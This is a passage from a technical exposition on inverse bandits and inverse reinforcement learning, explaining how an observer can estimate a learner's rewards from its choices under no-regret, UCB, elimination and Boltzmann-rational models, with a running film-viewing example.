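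The observer may also know from another source, for example, that nine out of ten viewers who settle on A are B-leaning. Guessing B-leaning is then right nine times out of ten. But when both kinds of viewer behave identically, watching one for 10,000 evenings doesn't change those odds.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) complain in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* that passive methods often lead to "trivial" impossibility results, because the data don't contain enough information. That description fits this proof quite well. They respond by letting the observer pay the agents, and they note that an observer that can influence an agent only through its own moves in a game faces a similar impossibility unless it knows more about the agent. Although the proof is easy, its conclusion is still relevant to an observer that can only watch, such as a service that has only a viewing history.

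The result also holds for learners whose choices depend on which option they rank second. Suppose two viewers try A, B and C on the first three evenings and then watch their favourite, except on evenings whose number is a perfect square (4, 9, 16 and so on up to 10,000). On those 99 evenings, the first viewer watches their second-best film, while the second watches their worst. Each viewer loses at most 101 in total reward over 10,000 evenings, for any rewards between 0 and 1, and the average loss per evening goes to zero as the number of evenings grows.

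If the first viewer is B-leaning and the second is C-leaning, both watch B on all 99 evenings. Their regrets are 20.8 and 80.2, but their viewing histories are identical: A 9,899 times, B 100 times and C once. An observer that knew which habit the viewer had could rank all three films correctly. One that knew only that the regret was low would probably take the 100 viewings of B as a sign that the viewer likes it, even though B is the second viewer's least favourite film.

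## What a learner's exploration gives away

The viewers in the last example returned to inferior films on a fixed schedule. Most practical learning algorithms instead use past rewards to determine when to stop testing a film. They drop a bad film after a few tries but keep testing one that is nearly as good as the favourite. An observer who knows how such a learner works can use this pattern to estimate the value of every film, including those the viewer stopped watching.

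Noisy rewards give the learner a reason to behave this way, because they make telling A from a close rival take many more viewings than telling A from a bad film. From here on, (1, 0.8, 0.2) and (1, 0.2, 0.8) are the two viewers' average rewards. Rewards on single evenings vary around these averages with a variance of 1 unless stated otherwise.

### Why few tries imply a large gap

Suppose C's average is Δ lower than A's. A viewer who gives up on C after N viewings risks abandoning the best film because of a bad run. If C were slightly better than A, the chance of results this poor would be roughly exp(−NΔ²/2), and giving up on C would leave the viewer with a worse film on nearly all of the T evenings. The expected loss is therefore proportional to T · exp(−NΔ²/2), and to keep it small the viewer must watch C at least about 2 log T / Δ² times.

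Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved the exact version in 1985. It covers learners whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T, whatever the average rewards are. As T grows, such a learner must try each inferior action a at least about this often:

E[N(a)] ≥ log T / KL(a, best)

Here the KL divergence compares the distribution of a's rewards with that of the best action's. For normal distributions with variance 1 it equals Δ²/2, which gives the figure of 2 log T / Δ² again. Solving for the gap gives

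gap(a) ≥ √(2 log T / N(a))

Over 10,000 evenings, 2 log T is about 18.4, so if the viewer watched C only 50 times, C's gap is at least about √(18.4/50) = 0.61. This points to the B-leaning viewer, for whom C's gap is 0.8 and about 29 viewings would be enough. The C-leaning viewer, for whom the gap is 0.2, would need about 460.

This rules out a viewer who likes all three films equally, which the regret limit f(T) alone could never do.

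The Lai–Robbins bound is asymptotic and applies to the average number of tries over many runs. A single viewer may give up on a film early through bad luck, and at T = 10,000 even the average can be well below the bound. The bound also doesn't cover many no-regret learners, including explore-then-commit, whose regret, of order T^(2/3), grows too fast for the theorem. An explore-then-commit viewer watches each film about 155 times before committing, whatever the rewards are. Applying the formula to that count would give a gap of at least 0.34 for B, although the B-leaning viewer's gap is 0.2.

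Many tries don't prove that a gap is small either, since a learner may explore more than it has to. To estimate the gap, the observer needs to know the learner's rule for dropping an action.

### Reading a gap from the last try

Guo and colleagues call the task of estimating average rewards from a learner's choices alone the "inverse bandit" problem. (Chan and colleagues had used the name for the same task three years earlier, before moving on to the robot that assists a learner.)

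Their first result limits what any observer can achieve. It concerns rewards that are either 0 or 1, with averages between 1/4 and 3/4. For each inferior action a, Guo and colleagues construct a second set of rewards that differs from the first only in a's average. In at least one of the two cases, the observer's expected error for a is at least

(1/16) · min(1, 1/√E[N(a)])

The two averages differ by an amount of order 1/√E[N(a)], which is too small for the learner to detect reliably in that many tries. The observer sees only the choices the learner made based on its rewards, so it can't detect the difference any more reliably. Seeing the rewards too would not change the smallest difference the observer can reliably detect, which halves when the number of tries quadruples.

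Guo and colleagues then show that an observer can nearly reach this limit for two common families of algorithm. A successive-elimination learner takes every remaining action once per round and keeps a running average of each one's rewards. It also works with a confidence width, a margin of error that shrinks with the number of tries n:

w(n) = √(2 log T / n)

The learner drops an action for good once its average is at least 2w(n) below the highest average, where w(n) is the width after n tries of that action. The difference first reaches this threshold just after the action's last try. The observer can count the tries, so it estimates the gap as 2w(n).

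For the B-leaning viewer over 10,000 evenings, ignoring noise, C is dropped after about 115 tries and B after about 1,842. The observer computes 2√(18.4/115) = 0.80 for C and 2√(18.4/1,842) = 0.20 for B, which are the true gaps.

An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) learner never permanently stops trying any action. At every step it takes the action with the highest sum of average and width, so an action it has rarely tried gets a large bonus. The observer finds the last time the learner took C and later returned to A. When the learner took C, C's sum was at least as high as A's, and by the time it returned to A, A's sum was at least as high as C's. A's average minus C's must therefore be close to the difference in widths, w(n_C) − w(n_A).

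Without noise, the B-leaning viewer would end up with 9,664 viewings of A, 310 of B and 26 of C. The widths are about 0.04, 0.24 and 0.84, and subtracting A's width from the other two again gives gaps of 0.20 for B and 0.80 for C. The Lai–Robbins bound can be rough at this horizon. It requires about 460 viewings of B, so an observer who applied it to the 310 would conclude that B's gap is at least 0.24, when it is actually 0.20.

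With noise, the estimates are only as good as the learner's own averages. Theorem 2 of Guo and colleagues states that, for either learner with K actions and T large enough, the expected error is at most a constant times

√(log(E[N(a)] · √K) / E[N(a)])

Apart from the logarithm, this matches the lower limit. An observer that saw every reward and averaged them would do about as well. (For gaps of 0.2 and 0.8, "large enough" means roughly 16,500 evenings, so the example above falls a little short of the guarantee.)

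The error therefore goes to zero for every film, not just the favourite. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who don't cite this work, write that the most one can hope to learn from a no-regret learner is its best action. That is true for an observer that knows only the regret limit, but one that knows the algorithm can learn more. The estimators would work even with the fixed rewards of their model, because a learner that follows these rules would still drop each film at a time that depends on that film's gap.

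### What the observer has to know about the algorithm

The two learners above have the same preferences, yet one watches C 115 times and the other 26 times. An observer who knows only that the number of tries is roughly proportional to log T / gap² might pick a constant c and estimate each gap as c · √(log T / N(a)). Guo and colleagues show that this method's error does not shrink, however long the observer watches. With c = √2, which suits the UCB learner in the long run, the estimates for the successive-elimination viewer would be 0.40 and 0.10, half the true gaps.

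However, both estimates are wrong by the same factor, so an observer that knows the type of algorithm but not the constants in its confidence width can still work out the ratios of the gaps. Guo and colleagues point out that many applications need only these ratios. Here the observer would learn that C's gap is four times B's. It could then distinguish the B-leaning viewer from the C-leaning one, for whom B's gap is four times C's, but not from a milder viewer with rewards (1, 0.9, 0.6).

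Ignoring learning altogether is worse. Chan and colleagues simulated five kinds of learner choosing among four options, and an observer that started with no idea of the options' values and saw five choices. When the observer had the right model of the learner, the probability density it assigned to the true values rose for all five kinds. When it assumed that the learner already knew the best option and occasionally made a mistake, the density was lower than with the right model for all five, and for three of them it fell below its starting level.

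### Why a worse learner can be more informative

Guo and colleagues vary the amount of exploration by replacing log T in the confidence width with (T^α − 1)/α, which approaches log T as α goes to zero. A larger α makes the learner slower to drop options, and regret then grows like T^α. At T = 10,000, log T is about 9.2, and setting α = 0.25 replaces it with 36.

The table shows the effect for the B-leaning viewer over 10,000 evenings. The counts leave out noise, and the errors are rough standard errors for the difference between each film's average and A's.

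| Learner | Viewings of B | Viewings of C | Regret | Error for B | Error for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, α = 0 | 310 | 26 | 83 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| UCB, α = 0.25 | 861 | 91 | 245 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Successive elimination, α = 0 | 1,842 | 115 | 460 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The worst film is the hardest to value because the viewer soon stops watching it. But the error is similar for both films as a share of the gap. The first viewer's choices determine each gap to within about a quarter of its size.

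If the learner is efficient, the observer must wait a very long time for a better estimate. With α = 0, the number of tries grows only like log T, so halving the error requires quadrupling log T, which raises the number of evenings from 10,000 to 10,000 trillion. With α = 0.25, halving the error takes about 190 times as many evenings, which is still a lot for a film service but feasible for a computer running experiments.

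Guo and colleagues' simulations support this. They ran a UCB learner 100 times on two actions with average rewards of 1 and 0.5, over horizons of 500 to 5,000 steps. The version with more regret gave smaller estimation errors. When they plotted squared error against regret instead of time, the results for different values of α fell on nearly the same line, and doubling the regret roughly halved the squared error. This matches the theory for two actions, where regret is the gap in average reward multiplied by the number of times the learner tries the worse action, so the error is of order √(gap / regret). With four actions worth 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the estimates were worst for the action with the lowest reward.

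Engineers looking for the charging protocol that gives a battery the longest life can let a bandit algorithm choose which protocol to test next. Guo and colleagues also tried the method on this problem, asking whether someone with only the list of tests, and none of the measured lifetimes, could work out how good each protocol is. They fitted lifetime distributions to data from real experiments and physical simulations, and ran a UCB learner on 20 protocols from a set of 224. The errors in the estimates fell as the list of tests grew longer.

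One protocol performed about equally well at high and low temperatures, but its value was easier to estimate at low temperatures. Average lifetimes range only from 901 to 962 charging cycles at low temperatures, compared with 573 to 1,208 at high temperatures. Because the gap is smaller, the algorithm tests the protocol more often before leaving it. In a similar test on gene data, the error for one gene hardly depended on whether the learner was choosing among 100, 200 or 400 genes. In all these tests the observer knew the algorithm and its settings, and no human learner took part.

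Regret alone doesn't inform an observer, as explore-then-commit shows, but a poor learner's choices can depend very closely on the rewards. Chan and colleagues consider a person who repeats an option after a success and switches to another at random after a failure. Suppose films A, B and C succeed 90, 70 and 10 per cent of the time. This viewer watches them on about 69, 23 and 8 per cent of evenings. They are not a no-regret learner, because they continue to average about 0.11 fewer successes per evening than they would by always watching A. But an observer can tell from each choice whether the previous film was a success. The observer can estimate B's success rate by calculating how often the viewer watches B again straight after B, and can do the same for C. After 10,000 evenings, both estimates are accurate to within about 0.01.

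In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a robot that intercepted this person's choices and modelled them correctly had a regret of 3.5 over 50 rounds, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. Across a dozen simulated learners, those whose first five choices carried more information about the best option tended to have lower regret with the robot's help (a correlation of −0.82).

### Recovering what the learner currently believes

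Both of Guo and colleagues' learners follow deterministic rules. They leave learners that choose partly at random as an open problem, and note that people are known to behave this way. Petriconi and colleagues study such learners, but they estimate how large the learner currently believes each gap to be, rather than its true size. A viewer who has been unlucky with C may think its gap is 1.0 when it is really 0.8, and will choose based on that belief.

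Their starting point is Thompson sampling, a popular method in which the learner draws a random value for each action from its current beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. The probability of choosing an action then equals the probability, by the learner's own lights, that it is the best one. This probability has no simple formula that an observer could invert, so Petriconi and colleagues work with learners that use a close approximation:

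q(a) = v((m(a) − κ) / s(a))

Here q(a) is the probability of choosing action a, m(a) is the learner's current estimate of the average reward from a, and s(a) is the learner's uncertainty about that estimate, measured as a standard deviation. The function v is a fixed S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The number κ is the same for all actions and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

An observer who knows q(a), s(a) and v can run the formula backwards to get m(a) − κ = s(a) · v⁻¹(q(a)). Subtracting this for one action from the same quantity for A removes the unknown κ:

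believed gap of a = s(A) · v⁻¹(q(A)) − s(a) · v⁻¹(q(a))

The learner's uncertainty is easy to work out, because it depends on how often the learner has tried each action and not on the rewards. If the learner starts with independent normal beliefs of variance 1 and the noise also has variance 1, then its uncertainty about action a is s(a) = 1/√(1 + N(a)), where N(a) is the number of times it has tried a.

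Suppose the viewer has watched A 24 times, B 8 times and C 3 times, and now chooses them with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The uncertainties are 0.2, 0.33 and 0.5. If v is the cumulative normal curve, v⁻¹ of the three probabilities is 0.25, −0.52 and −1.28. The viewer therefore believes that A's reward exceeds B's by 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.33 × 0.52 = 0.23 and C's by 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.69. After 35 evenings, these beliefs are already close to the B-leaning rewards.

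Unlike in Guo and colleagues' method, the observer doesn't need to know the exact algorithm, but it does need the learner's initial uncertainty, the variance of the noise and a curve v that fits reasonably well. It also needs the choice probabilities, which are the hardest to obtain because the observer sees only one choice each evening. Petriconi and colleagues deal with this mainly by studying learners that update their beliefs only once per batch. The probabilities stay fixed within a batch, so the observer can estimate them by counting. With four actions and 20,000 rounds in batches of 1,000, their bound puts every estimated probability within 0.064 of the truth with 95 per cent confidence. Larger batches make the estimates more accurate but slow the learning.

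Errors of this size do little harm while the learner is undecided, but they make the calculation unreliable once it has nearly settled. If B's probability is 30 per cent and the observer's estimate is too high by a tenth of a percentage point, v⁻¹ changes by about 0.003. If the true probability is 0.1 per cent, the same error changes it by 0.21, about seventy times as much. If B doesn't appear in the batch at all, the observer estimates its probability as zero, and the calculated believed gap is infinite.

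Petriconi and colleagues avoid such rounds by setting a minimum, γ, for the probabilities of the chosen action and the eventual favourite. With the error of 0.064 above, their guarantee requires a γ of more than about 0.13. As the learner settles, fewer rounds meet this minimum.

Their experiments used four actions with average rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An observer with the exact probabilities and the right formula recovered the learner's beliefs up to rounding error. They also applied the formula, again with the exact probabilities, to learners that don't quite follow it, including Thompson sampling itself. This produced nonzero errors, which were smallest for Thompson sampling and largest for Maillard sampling, which forms its estimates differently.

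In this test γ was 0.4, so the results cover only rounds in which the learner was almost equally likely to choose its favourite action or one other. The paper's main error measure divides the total error on usable rounds by the total number of rounds, so it falls as usable rounds become rare, but the error per usable round levelled off. A wrong assumption about the learner's initial uncertainty mattered most at the beginning and less as the learner gathered data.

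A film service that has lost film A can best predict what a viewer will pick next from the viewer's beliefs. Those beliefs are a less reliable guide to what the viewer would enjoy. If a viewer gave up on C after 26 viewings, their estimate of C is typically off by 0.2, and they will not correct it without watching C again.

### Features, contexts and sequences of choices

So far, trying one film has told the viewer nothing about the others. In a linear bandit, each option has known features, such as how much comedy and how much action a film contains, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. An observer who learns the weights can work out the average reward of films the viewer never watched. For example, if film D's features are an even blend of A's and B's, the B-leaning viewer's average reward for D must be 0.9.

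In *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024), Guha, James and colleagues study how an observer can recover a learner's reward function from a single sequence of its choices. The learner uses Phased Elimination, which drops actions in stages as its estimates of the reward weights improve. The observer's error shrinks at a rate that depends on the geometry of the action set. They also prove a lower limit on the error of any such method, and test theirs on simulated data and on a sequence built from the MovieLens film ratings.

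Exploration is unhelpful to an observer that wants to find only the best action. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits Without Rewards*, the learner's best action depends on circumstances such as the time of day. The observer discards an initial stretch of the learner's choices and imitates the rest. With N observations, its error shrinks like 1/√N, ignoring logarithmic factors. Guo and colleagues' estimators depend most on the early choices that this observer discards.

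When choices lead from state to state, the early mistakes are informative in another way, because they take the learner to states that an expert would avoid. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) assume that the learner keeps improving its policy by soft policy iteration. The learner works out the value of taking each action and then following its old policy. Its new policy chooses higher-valued actions more often, following the Boltzmann rule.

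An observer with two successive policies can reverse this step. The observer first uses the new policy's probabilities to work out the values that the learner calculated under the old policy, up to a constant in each state. Subtracting what the old policy would have gone on to earn then leaves the immediate reward, up to potential shaping. In the earlier example with the sequel, this subtraction takes B's total value of 1.7 down to its own reward of 0.8. Jacq and colleagues report that, on tasks with discrete and with continuous states and actions, an observer that optimised the recovered reward could outperform the learner it had watched, which copying the learner's latest policy could not achieve.

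Two later methods, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, assume instead that the learner adjusts its policy in a direction that raises its expected reward. The second method also assumes that the step size, called the learning rate, is known.

The learning rate plays much the same role here as the confidence width in Guo and colleagues' work. Doubling all rewards and halving the learning rate produces the same adjustments, so an observer that doesn't know the rate can recover the rewards only up to scale. Guo and colleagues say that the methods available when they wrote, including the first two of these three, need many demonstrations and have no guarantee for a finite amount of data. Their own estimators need just one run of the learner, but they apply only to problems with a single state.

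## How Boltzmann-rational choice makes every action's value visible

An efficient bandit learner soon stops trying bad films, so the observer gets little new information about them. A Boltzmann learner picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's estimated value), so it never stops watching films it has found to be inferior, although it watches the worst ones least. An observer that knows β can infer the value of every film from how often the learner watches each one.

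The exponential is one version of a rule that psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. As Decision Science News summarises it, each option has a positive strength, and the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. The Boltzmann rule sets the strength to exp(β × value). For the B-leaning rewards (1, 0.8, 0.2) and β = 5, the strengths of A, B and C are e⁵, e⁴ and e¹, or about 148.4, 54.6 and 2.7. Over 1,000 evenings, a viewer who knows these rewards watches A about 721 times, B 265 times and C 13 times.

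### Reading the gaps from log ratios

Dividing one choice probability by another cancels the sum of the strengths, which leaves

p(a)/p(b) = exp(β · [R(a) − R(b)])

and therefore

R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) · log(p(a)/p(b))

For the counts above, log(721/265)/5 = 0.20 and log(721/13)/5 = 0.80, which are the gaps of B and C. For a C-leaning viewer, the two smaller counts would be swapped, so even a single viewing of B is 20 times as likely to come from the B-leaning viewer as from the C-leaning one. The observer can also predict that if A leaves the catalogue, the B-leaning viewer will pick B on about 95 per cent of evenings, because B remains 20 times as likely as C.

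Testing whether the viewer follows this rule takes choices from several catalogues, because any nonzero frequencies from a single catalogue fit some set of rewards. If the viewer chooses between two films at a time, the log-odds must add up. If they are 1 for A over B and 3 for B over C, they must be 4 for A over C (probabilities of 73, 95 and 98 per cent). *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this condition to define coherent preferences in trained AI agents. Its test fits a score for each object to three quarters of the data, then checks how often the scores predict which of two objects the agent picks more often in the remaining quarter. This checks the order of the scores but not the sizes of the differences between them, which the observer needs here.

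Economists and computer scientists arrived at the exponential for different reasons. In the economists' version, which Rawat and Rust describe, the agent always takes the best option, but each option's reward includes a random shock that the observer can't see. If the shocks follow an extreme-value distribution, the observer sees Boltzmann choices. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) instead choose the most random policy that matches certain averages of the observed behaviour, and they prove that it has the smallest worst-case prediction error. They tried this on five clumsy demonstrations of hovering in a helicopter simulator. The best controller for the cost function they recovered was never worse than the demonstrations and often better.

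### The averaging strategy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn the log ratios into a method for an observer whose learner is still improving. Before each step t, the observer works out p_t(a), the share of earlier steps on which the learner took action a. It then guesses the rewards that would make a Boltzmann agent choose with exactly these probabilities. Since the ratios determine only differences, the observer also needs the sum of the rewards, σ:

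R_t(a) = (1/β) · [log p_t(a) − average of log p_t] + σ/|A|

With σ = 2 and counts of 721, 265 and 13, the guess is (1.00, 0.80, 0.20).

A viewer who is still learning chooses based on estimated rewards, which may be wrong. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the learner's largest estimation error at each step, summed over T steps, is at most f(T), where f grows no faster than T^α for some α below 1. Here f bounds the learner's errors about its own rewards, not its regret. Proposition 5 then bounds the observer's errors in three steps.

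First, the observed frequencies approach the learner's average policy p̄_t, the average of the probabilities with which it chose on each earlier step. The number of times the learner took an action, minus the sum of those probabilities, is a running total that changes by at most 1 per step, and the expected change is always zero. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far such a total can drift. With probability at least 1 − ε, for every action and every step,

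|p_t(a) − p̄_t(a)| < √(2 log(2|A|(T−1)/ε) / (t−1))

Second, the learner's average policy approaches p*, the Boltzmann policy for the true rewards. If no estimate is wrong by more than x, no choice probability is wrong by more than βx/2. Averaging over the earlier steps gives

|p̄_t(a) − p*(a)| ≤ (β/2) · f(t−1)/(t−1)

The factor of ½ comes from a property of the Boltzmann formula, also called softmax. In *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, Nair (2025) proves that this factor holds for a family of distance measures and that no smaller factor works for the largest error. Earlier analyses typically used a factor of 1, which would double this part of the bound.

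The third step turns errors in probability into errors in value. The logarithms of two probabilities differ by at most the difference between the probabilities divided by the smaller one. Let κ_t be the smallest probability that any action has under either p_t or p*. Subtracting the average logarithm can at most double the error, so

max |R_t − R*| ≤ (2/(βκ_t)) · max |p_t − p*|

Putting the three together gives

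max |R_t − R*| ≤ (2/(βκ_t)) · √(2 log(2|A|(T−1)/ε) / (t−1)) + (1/κ_t) · f(t−1)/(t−1)

If f(t) = √t, the total error is of order √(T log T), so the average error goes to zero for every film. For a learner known only to be no-regret, the total error for one of the two film viewers was at least 0.3T.

### The cost of rare choices

The factor 1/κ can be very large. If the observer estimates A's probability as 0.73 when it is 0.72, the logarithm of that probability is off by 0.014. The same 0.01 error for C, 0.023 instead of 0.013, puts the logarithm off by 0.57. For rewards between 0 and 1, κ can be as small as about e^(−β)/|A|, so the guarantee can weaken exponentially as β rises.

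At β = 5, κ is about 0.013. With ε = 0.05, the first term of the bound is still 1.6 after 10,000 evenings, which is more than the range of the rewards. It takes about 3.6 million evenings to fall to 0.1. In practice, the method is much more accurate than the bound guarantees. If the viewer knows their rewards from the start, the observer's estimate of C's gap after 10,000 evenings is typically off by only 0.02.

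A period of learning causes a larger error. Suppose the viewer chooses at random for the first 100 evenings and knows the rewards after that. The random period adds about 33 viewings of each film, which hardly matters for A and B. But after 1,000 evenings, C has about 45 viewings instead of 13, and the observer estimates its gap at 0.54 instead of 0.80. After 10,000 evenings, the estimate is still 0.76. Discarding the early choices would remove the error, but the averaging strategy weights every evening equally.

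The table shows how β affects what the observer sees when the viewer is B-leaning and already knows the rewards. The last two columns are for 10,000 evenings.

| β | A | B | C | Average wait for C | Regret | Typical error for C's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 36% | 20% | 5 evenings | 2,307 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 72% | 27% | 1.3% | 76 evenings | 636 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 98% | 1.8% | 0.00001% | 9 million evenings | 36 | no estimate |

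When β is low, the viewer sees C often, but the choices depend only weakly on the rewards. As β rises, the choices depend more strongly on the rewards, but C appears less often, until it hardly ever appears. This viewer's error is smallest, at about 0.015, when β is near 3.

The averaging strategy produces no guess until the learner has tried every action, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The error count in Proposition 5 therefore starts only at that point. At β = 20, this leaves out roughly the first nine million evenings, although the observer can learn a lot much sooner. If C hasn't appeared in 10,000 evenings, its probability is very likely below 3 in 10,000, which puts its gap at 0.40 or more. This rules out the C-leaning viewer, whose gap for C is 0.2. For a Boltzmann learner, unlike a no-regret learner in general, never choosing an action is evidence against that action.

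### Mistakes that never stop

The Regret column conflicts with the idea of a no-regret learner. As a Boltzmann learner's estimates approach the truth, its expected loss per step approaches

Σ gap(a) · p*(a)

With a finite β, every action has a positive probability, so the sum is zero only if all the actions tie for best. Otherwise, the learner's regret grows in proportion to T. At β = 5, the B-leaning viewer loses about 0.064 every evening, indefinitely.

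A learner with a fixed, finite β and unequal rewards therefore can't be a no-regret learner, so the Boltzmann assumption replaces the no-regret assumption instead of adding to it. At high β, the difference can take a long time to appear. With β = 20, the expected regret stays below √T for about 77,000 evenings, and until then the viewer would look like a learner with f(T) = √T.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues stress that Boltzmann rationality describes an agent that can't fully optimise, not one that is exploring. The learning comes from the separate assumption that the estimates converge. On the economists' reading, the viewings of C aren't mistakes, because the viewer was in the mood for it on those evenings. The 0.064 is then a loss only relative to average enjoyment.

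Mistakes help the observer only if their frequency depends on how bad they are. A viewer who watches the favourite on 90 per cent of evenings and picks at random on the rest also has regret that grows forever, but watches B and C equally often. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the choices of such "epsilon-greedy" agents reveal only the best action. The paper extends its identification result beyond the exponential rule to a broad class of rules in which choice probabilities vary smoothly with value, although an observer that assumes the wrong rule will recover different rewards.

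If β rises towards infinity, a Boltzmann learner can become a no-regret learner. The cost to the observer depends on how fast β rises. Suppose that the viewer knows the rewards and β equals log t on evening t. The probability of choosing a film with gap g is then roughly t^(−g). B's count grows like T^0.8 and C's like T^0.2, so the average regret goes to zero even though the viewer never gives up on either film. An observer that knows how β rises can eventually recover both gaps, but doubling the number of viewings of C takes 32 times as many evenings. (Proposition 5 doesn't cover this case, because κ goes to zero and the log ratios have a different β every evening.)

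If β rises twice as fast, C's probability falls like t^(−1.6). The viewer will then watch C fewer than three times on average, however long the observer waits. Petriconi and colleagues found a similar problem for bandit learners that have nearly settled on one action.

Efficient learning requires β to rise even faster. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner choosing between two actions whose average rewards differ by Δ. Even if the learner knows both averages, β must rise at least about as fast as (log t)/Δ to keep the regret logarithmic. For B's gap of 0.2, that rate is 5 log t, which makes C's probability fall like t^(−4).

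When the learner doesn't know its rewards, raising β quickly is also risky. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give an example with one option whose reward is always ½ and another whose reward is 1 slightly more than half the time and 0 otherwise. If the second option gives 0 on its first tries and β is above 2 log t from the start, the learner may never go back to it, and its expected regret grows in proportion to T. Keeping β at 1 for an initial period solves this, but the length of that period depends on T and the gap Δ. For two films with a gap of 0.2 and T = 10,000, their formula gives about 20,000 evenings, twice as many as are available.

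Their better solution adds random noise to each action's average reward, with less noise for actions the learner has tried more often. This learner doesn't need to know T or Δ, and its regret grows only as (log T)². But its choice probabilities no longer have a simple formula, so the observer can't calculate the gaps from log ratios.

### Several states and the return of reward shaping

When choices lead from state to state, the Boltzmann learner in Abdel Sadek and colleagues chooses by action value instead of immediate reward. The observer applies the averaging strategy separately in each state, using the choices that the learner made there. Proposition 6 bounds the total error after weighting each state by

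v_t(s) = √(N(s)/(t−1))

where N(s) is the number of visits to s before step t.

The weights offset the shortage of data in rarely visited states. Suppose the learner is in some state on one step in a hundred. The observer has a hundredth of the data there, so its sampling error is about ten times as large, but the weight is one tenth. If the learner's own errors in a state add up to at most the square root of the number of visits, the weighted total is of order |S|√(T log T), again with a factor of 1/κ. States in which the learner hasn't yet tried every action don't count, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

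Log ratios reveal differences between action values within a state, but not how good it is to be in that state. In the earlier example with two evenings left, A's action value of 1.2 includes 0.2 for C, the only film left for tomorrow. B's 1.7 includes 0.9 for the sequel. If the observer considers only these two options, tonight's choices reveal the difference of 0.5. Tomorrow's choices reveal nothing, because either way there is only one film to watch.

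The same behaviour would follow if A were worth 1.2 and B 1.7 tonight, and both of tomorrow's films were worth nothing. The two explanations give different predictions if the service withdraws the sequel, so that B also leaves only C for tomorrow. Under the original rewards A is then better, by 1.2 to 1.0, but under the alternative B is still better.

This is potential shaping. Suppose the observer's action values are too high by c(s) for every action in state s. It works out each reward by subtracting the best value available in the next state:

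R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

The reward it obtains is then wrong by c(s) − E[c(s′)]. With Φ = −c, this error is the average of Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is exactly the change that potential shaping makes. In the example, Φ is 0.2 after A and 0.9 after B, so the error moves tomorrow's rewards to tonight.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by fixing the sum of the action values in each state. With one state, this only sets a harmless constant. With several, the sums contain information about how good each state is. To recover the rewards, the observer must get that information elsewhere. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao and colleagues count what is missing. With n states and k actions, a policy provides n × (k − 1) independent numbers and the reward function has n × k, so one number per state remains free.

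Nothing else about the reward of an action in a state is ambiguous. Skalse and colleagues prove this by showing that Boltzmann policies depend on the rewards only through the advantages, meaning each action's value minus the value of the state. Skalse and Abate state that two reward functions give the same Boltzmann-rational policy if and only if they differ by shaping and by a change that leaves each action's average reward the same. The second change is possible only if rewards depend on the next state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a result of this kind to general state and action spaces, where rewards for situations that never occur under the policy are also undetermined.

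Papers differ in how they model the agent's later choices. The Q* of Abdel Sadek and colleagues assumes perfect choices from the next step on, even though the learner will keep making mistakes. Ziebart and colleagues replace the maximum with a soft maximum, which for a general β is (1/β) · log Σ exp(βQ). For the three films at β = 5, this is 1.065 instead of 1, and for three films worth 1 each it is 1.22. Having several good options raises the soft maximum above the ordinary one, by up to log(|A|)/β, so an observer that uses the wrong version will misjudge actions that lead to more or fewer choices.

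With the soft maximum, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an explicit formula for every compatible reward function. Without discounting of future rewards, it is

R(s, a) = f(s) + (1/β) · log p(a|s) − E[f(s′)]

where f can be any function of the state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains the freedom in the same way: a constant that depends only on the state shifts the scores of all its actions equally. It then selects one reward function by a normalisation, which makes the answer unique but can't show that it is the true one.

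A similar constant appears when several agents affect each other's rewards. In *DIML*, An and Du (2026) assume that each agent follows the Boltzmann rule given what the others do, and they prove that its choices reveal the payoff differences between its own actions. Suppose two flatmates each pick a film, and each one's enjoyment depends on both choices. An observer can learn how much more the first prefers A to B when the second watches A, but not whether the first would rather the second watched something else, because that preference changes the value of all the first flatmate's options by the same amount. If β is unknown, the observer can learn the differences only up to scale.

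The theorem leaves out learning, but An and Du also simulated groups of up to 300 agents that responded to a running average of their payoffs. Their method recovered the payoff differences well as long as it used the right model of how the agents learned.

### Two conjectures about the KL divergence

Proposition 5 concerns the largest error in the rewards. For the KL divergence between Boltzmann policies, Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer only two conjectures. They conjecture that some method keeps the total divergence at or below order β√(|A|T) when there is one state, and that some method achieves β√T times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions when there are several. No later paper appears to have proved or refuted either conjecture.

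Proposition 5 comes close to the first conjecture. The KL divergence is at most 2β times the largest error in the rewards, so for a learner with f(T) = √T the total divergence is of order √(T log T) once every action has appeared. But the bound still has a factor of 1/κ, which can grow exponentially with β, whereas the conjecture allows only a factor of β.

A short argument removes κ for this learner. After n choices, n · KL(p_n‖p*) is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the observed sequence if every choice had followed the frequencies p_n, divided by its probability under p*. This logarithm splits into two parts.

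- The first compares p_n with the probabilities that the learner actually used. For any frequencies fixed in advance, the expected ratio is at most 1. There are at most (n+1)^(|A|−1) possible sets of frequencies, so the expected logarithm is at most (|A|−1) · log(n+1), even though the observer picks the set that fits best.
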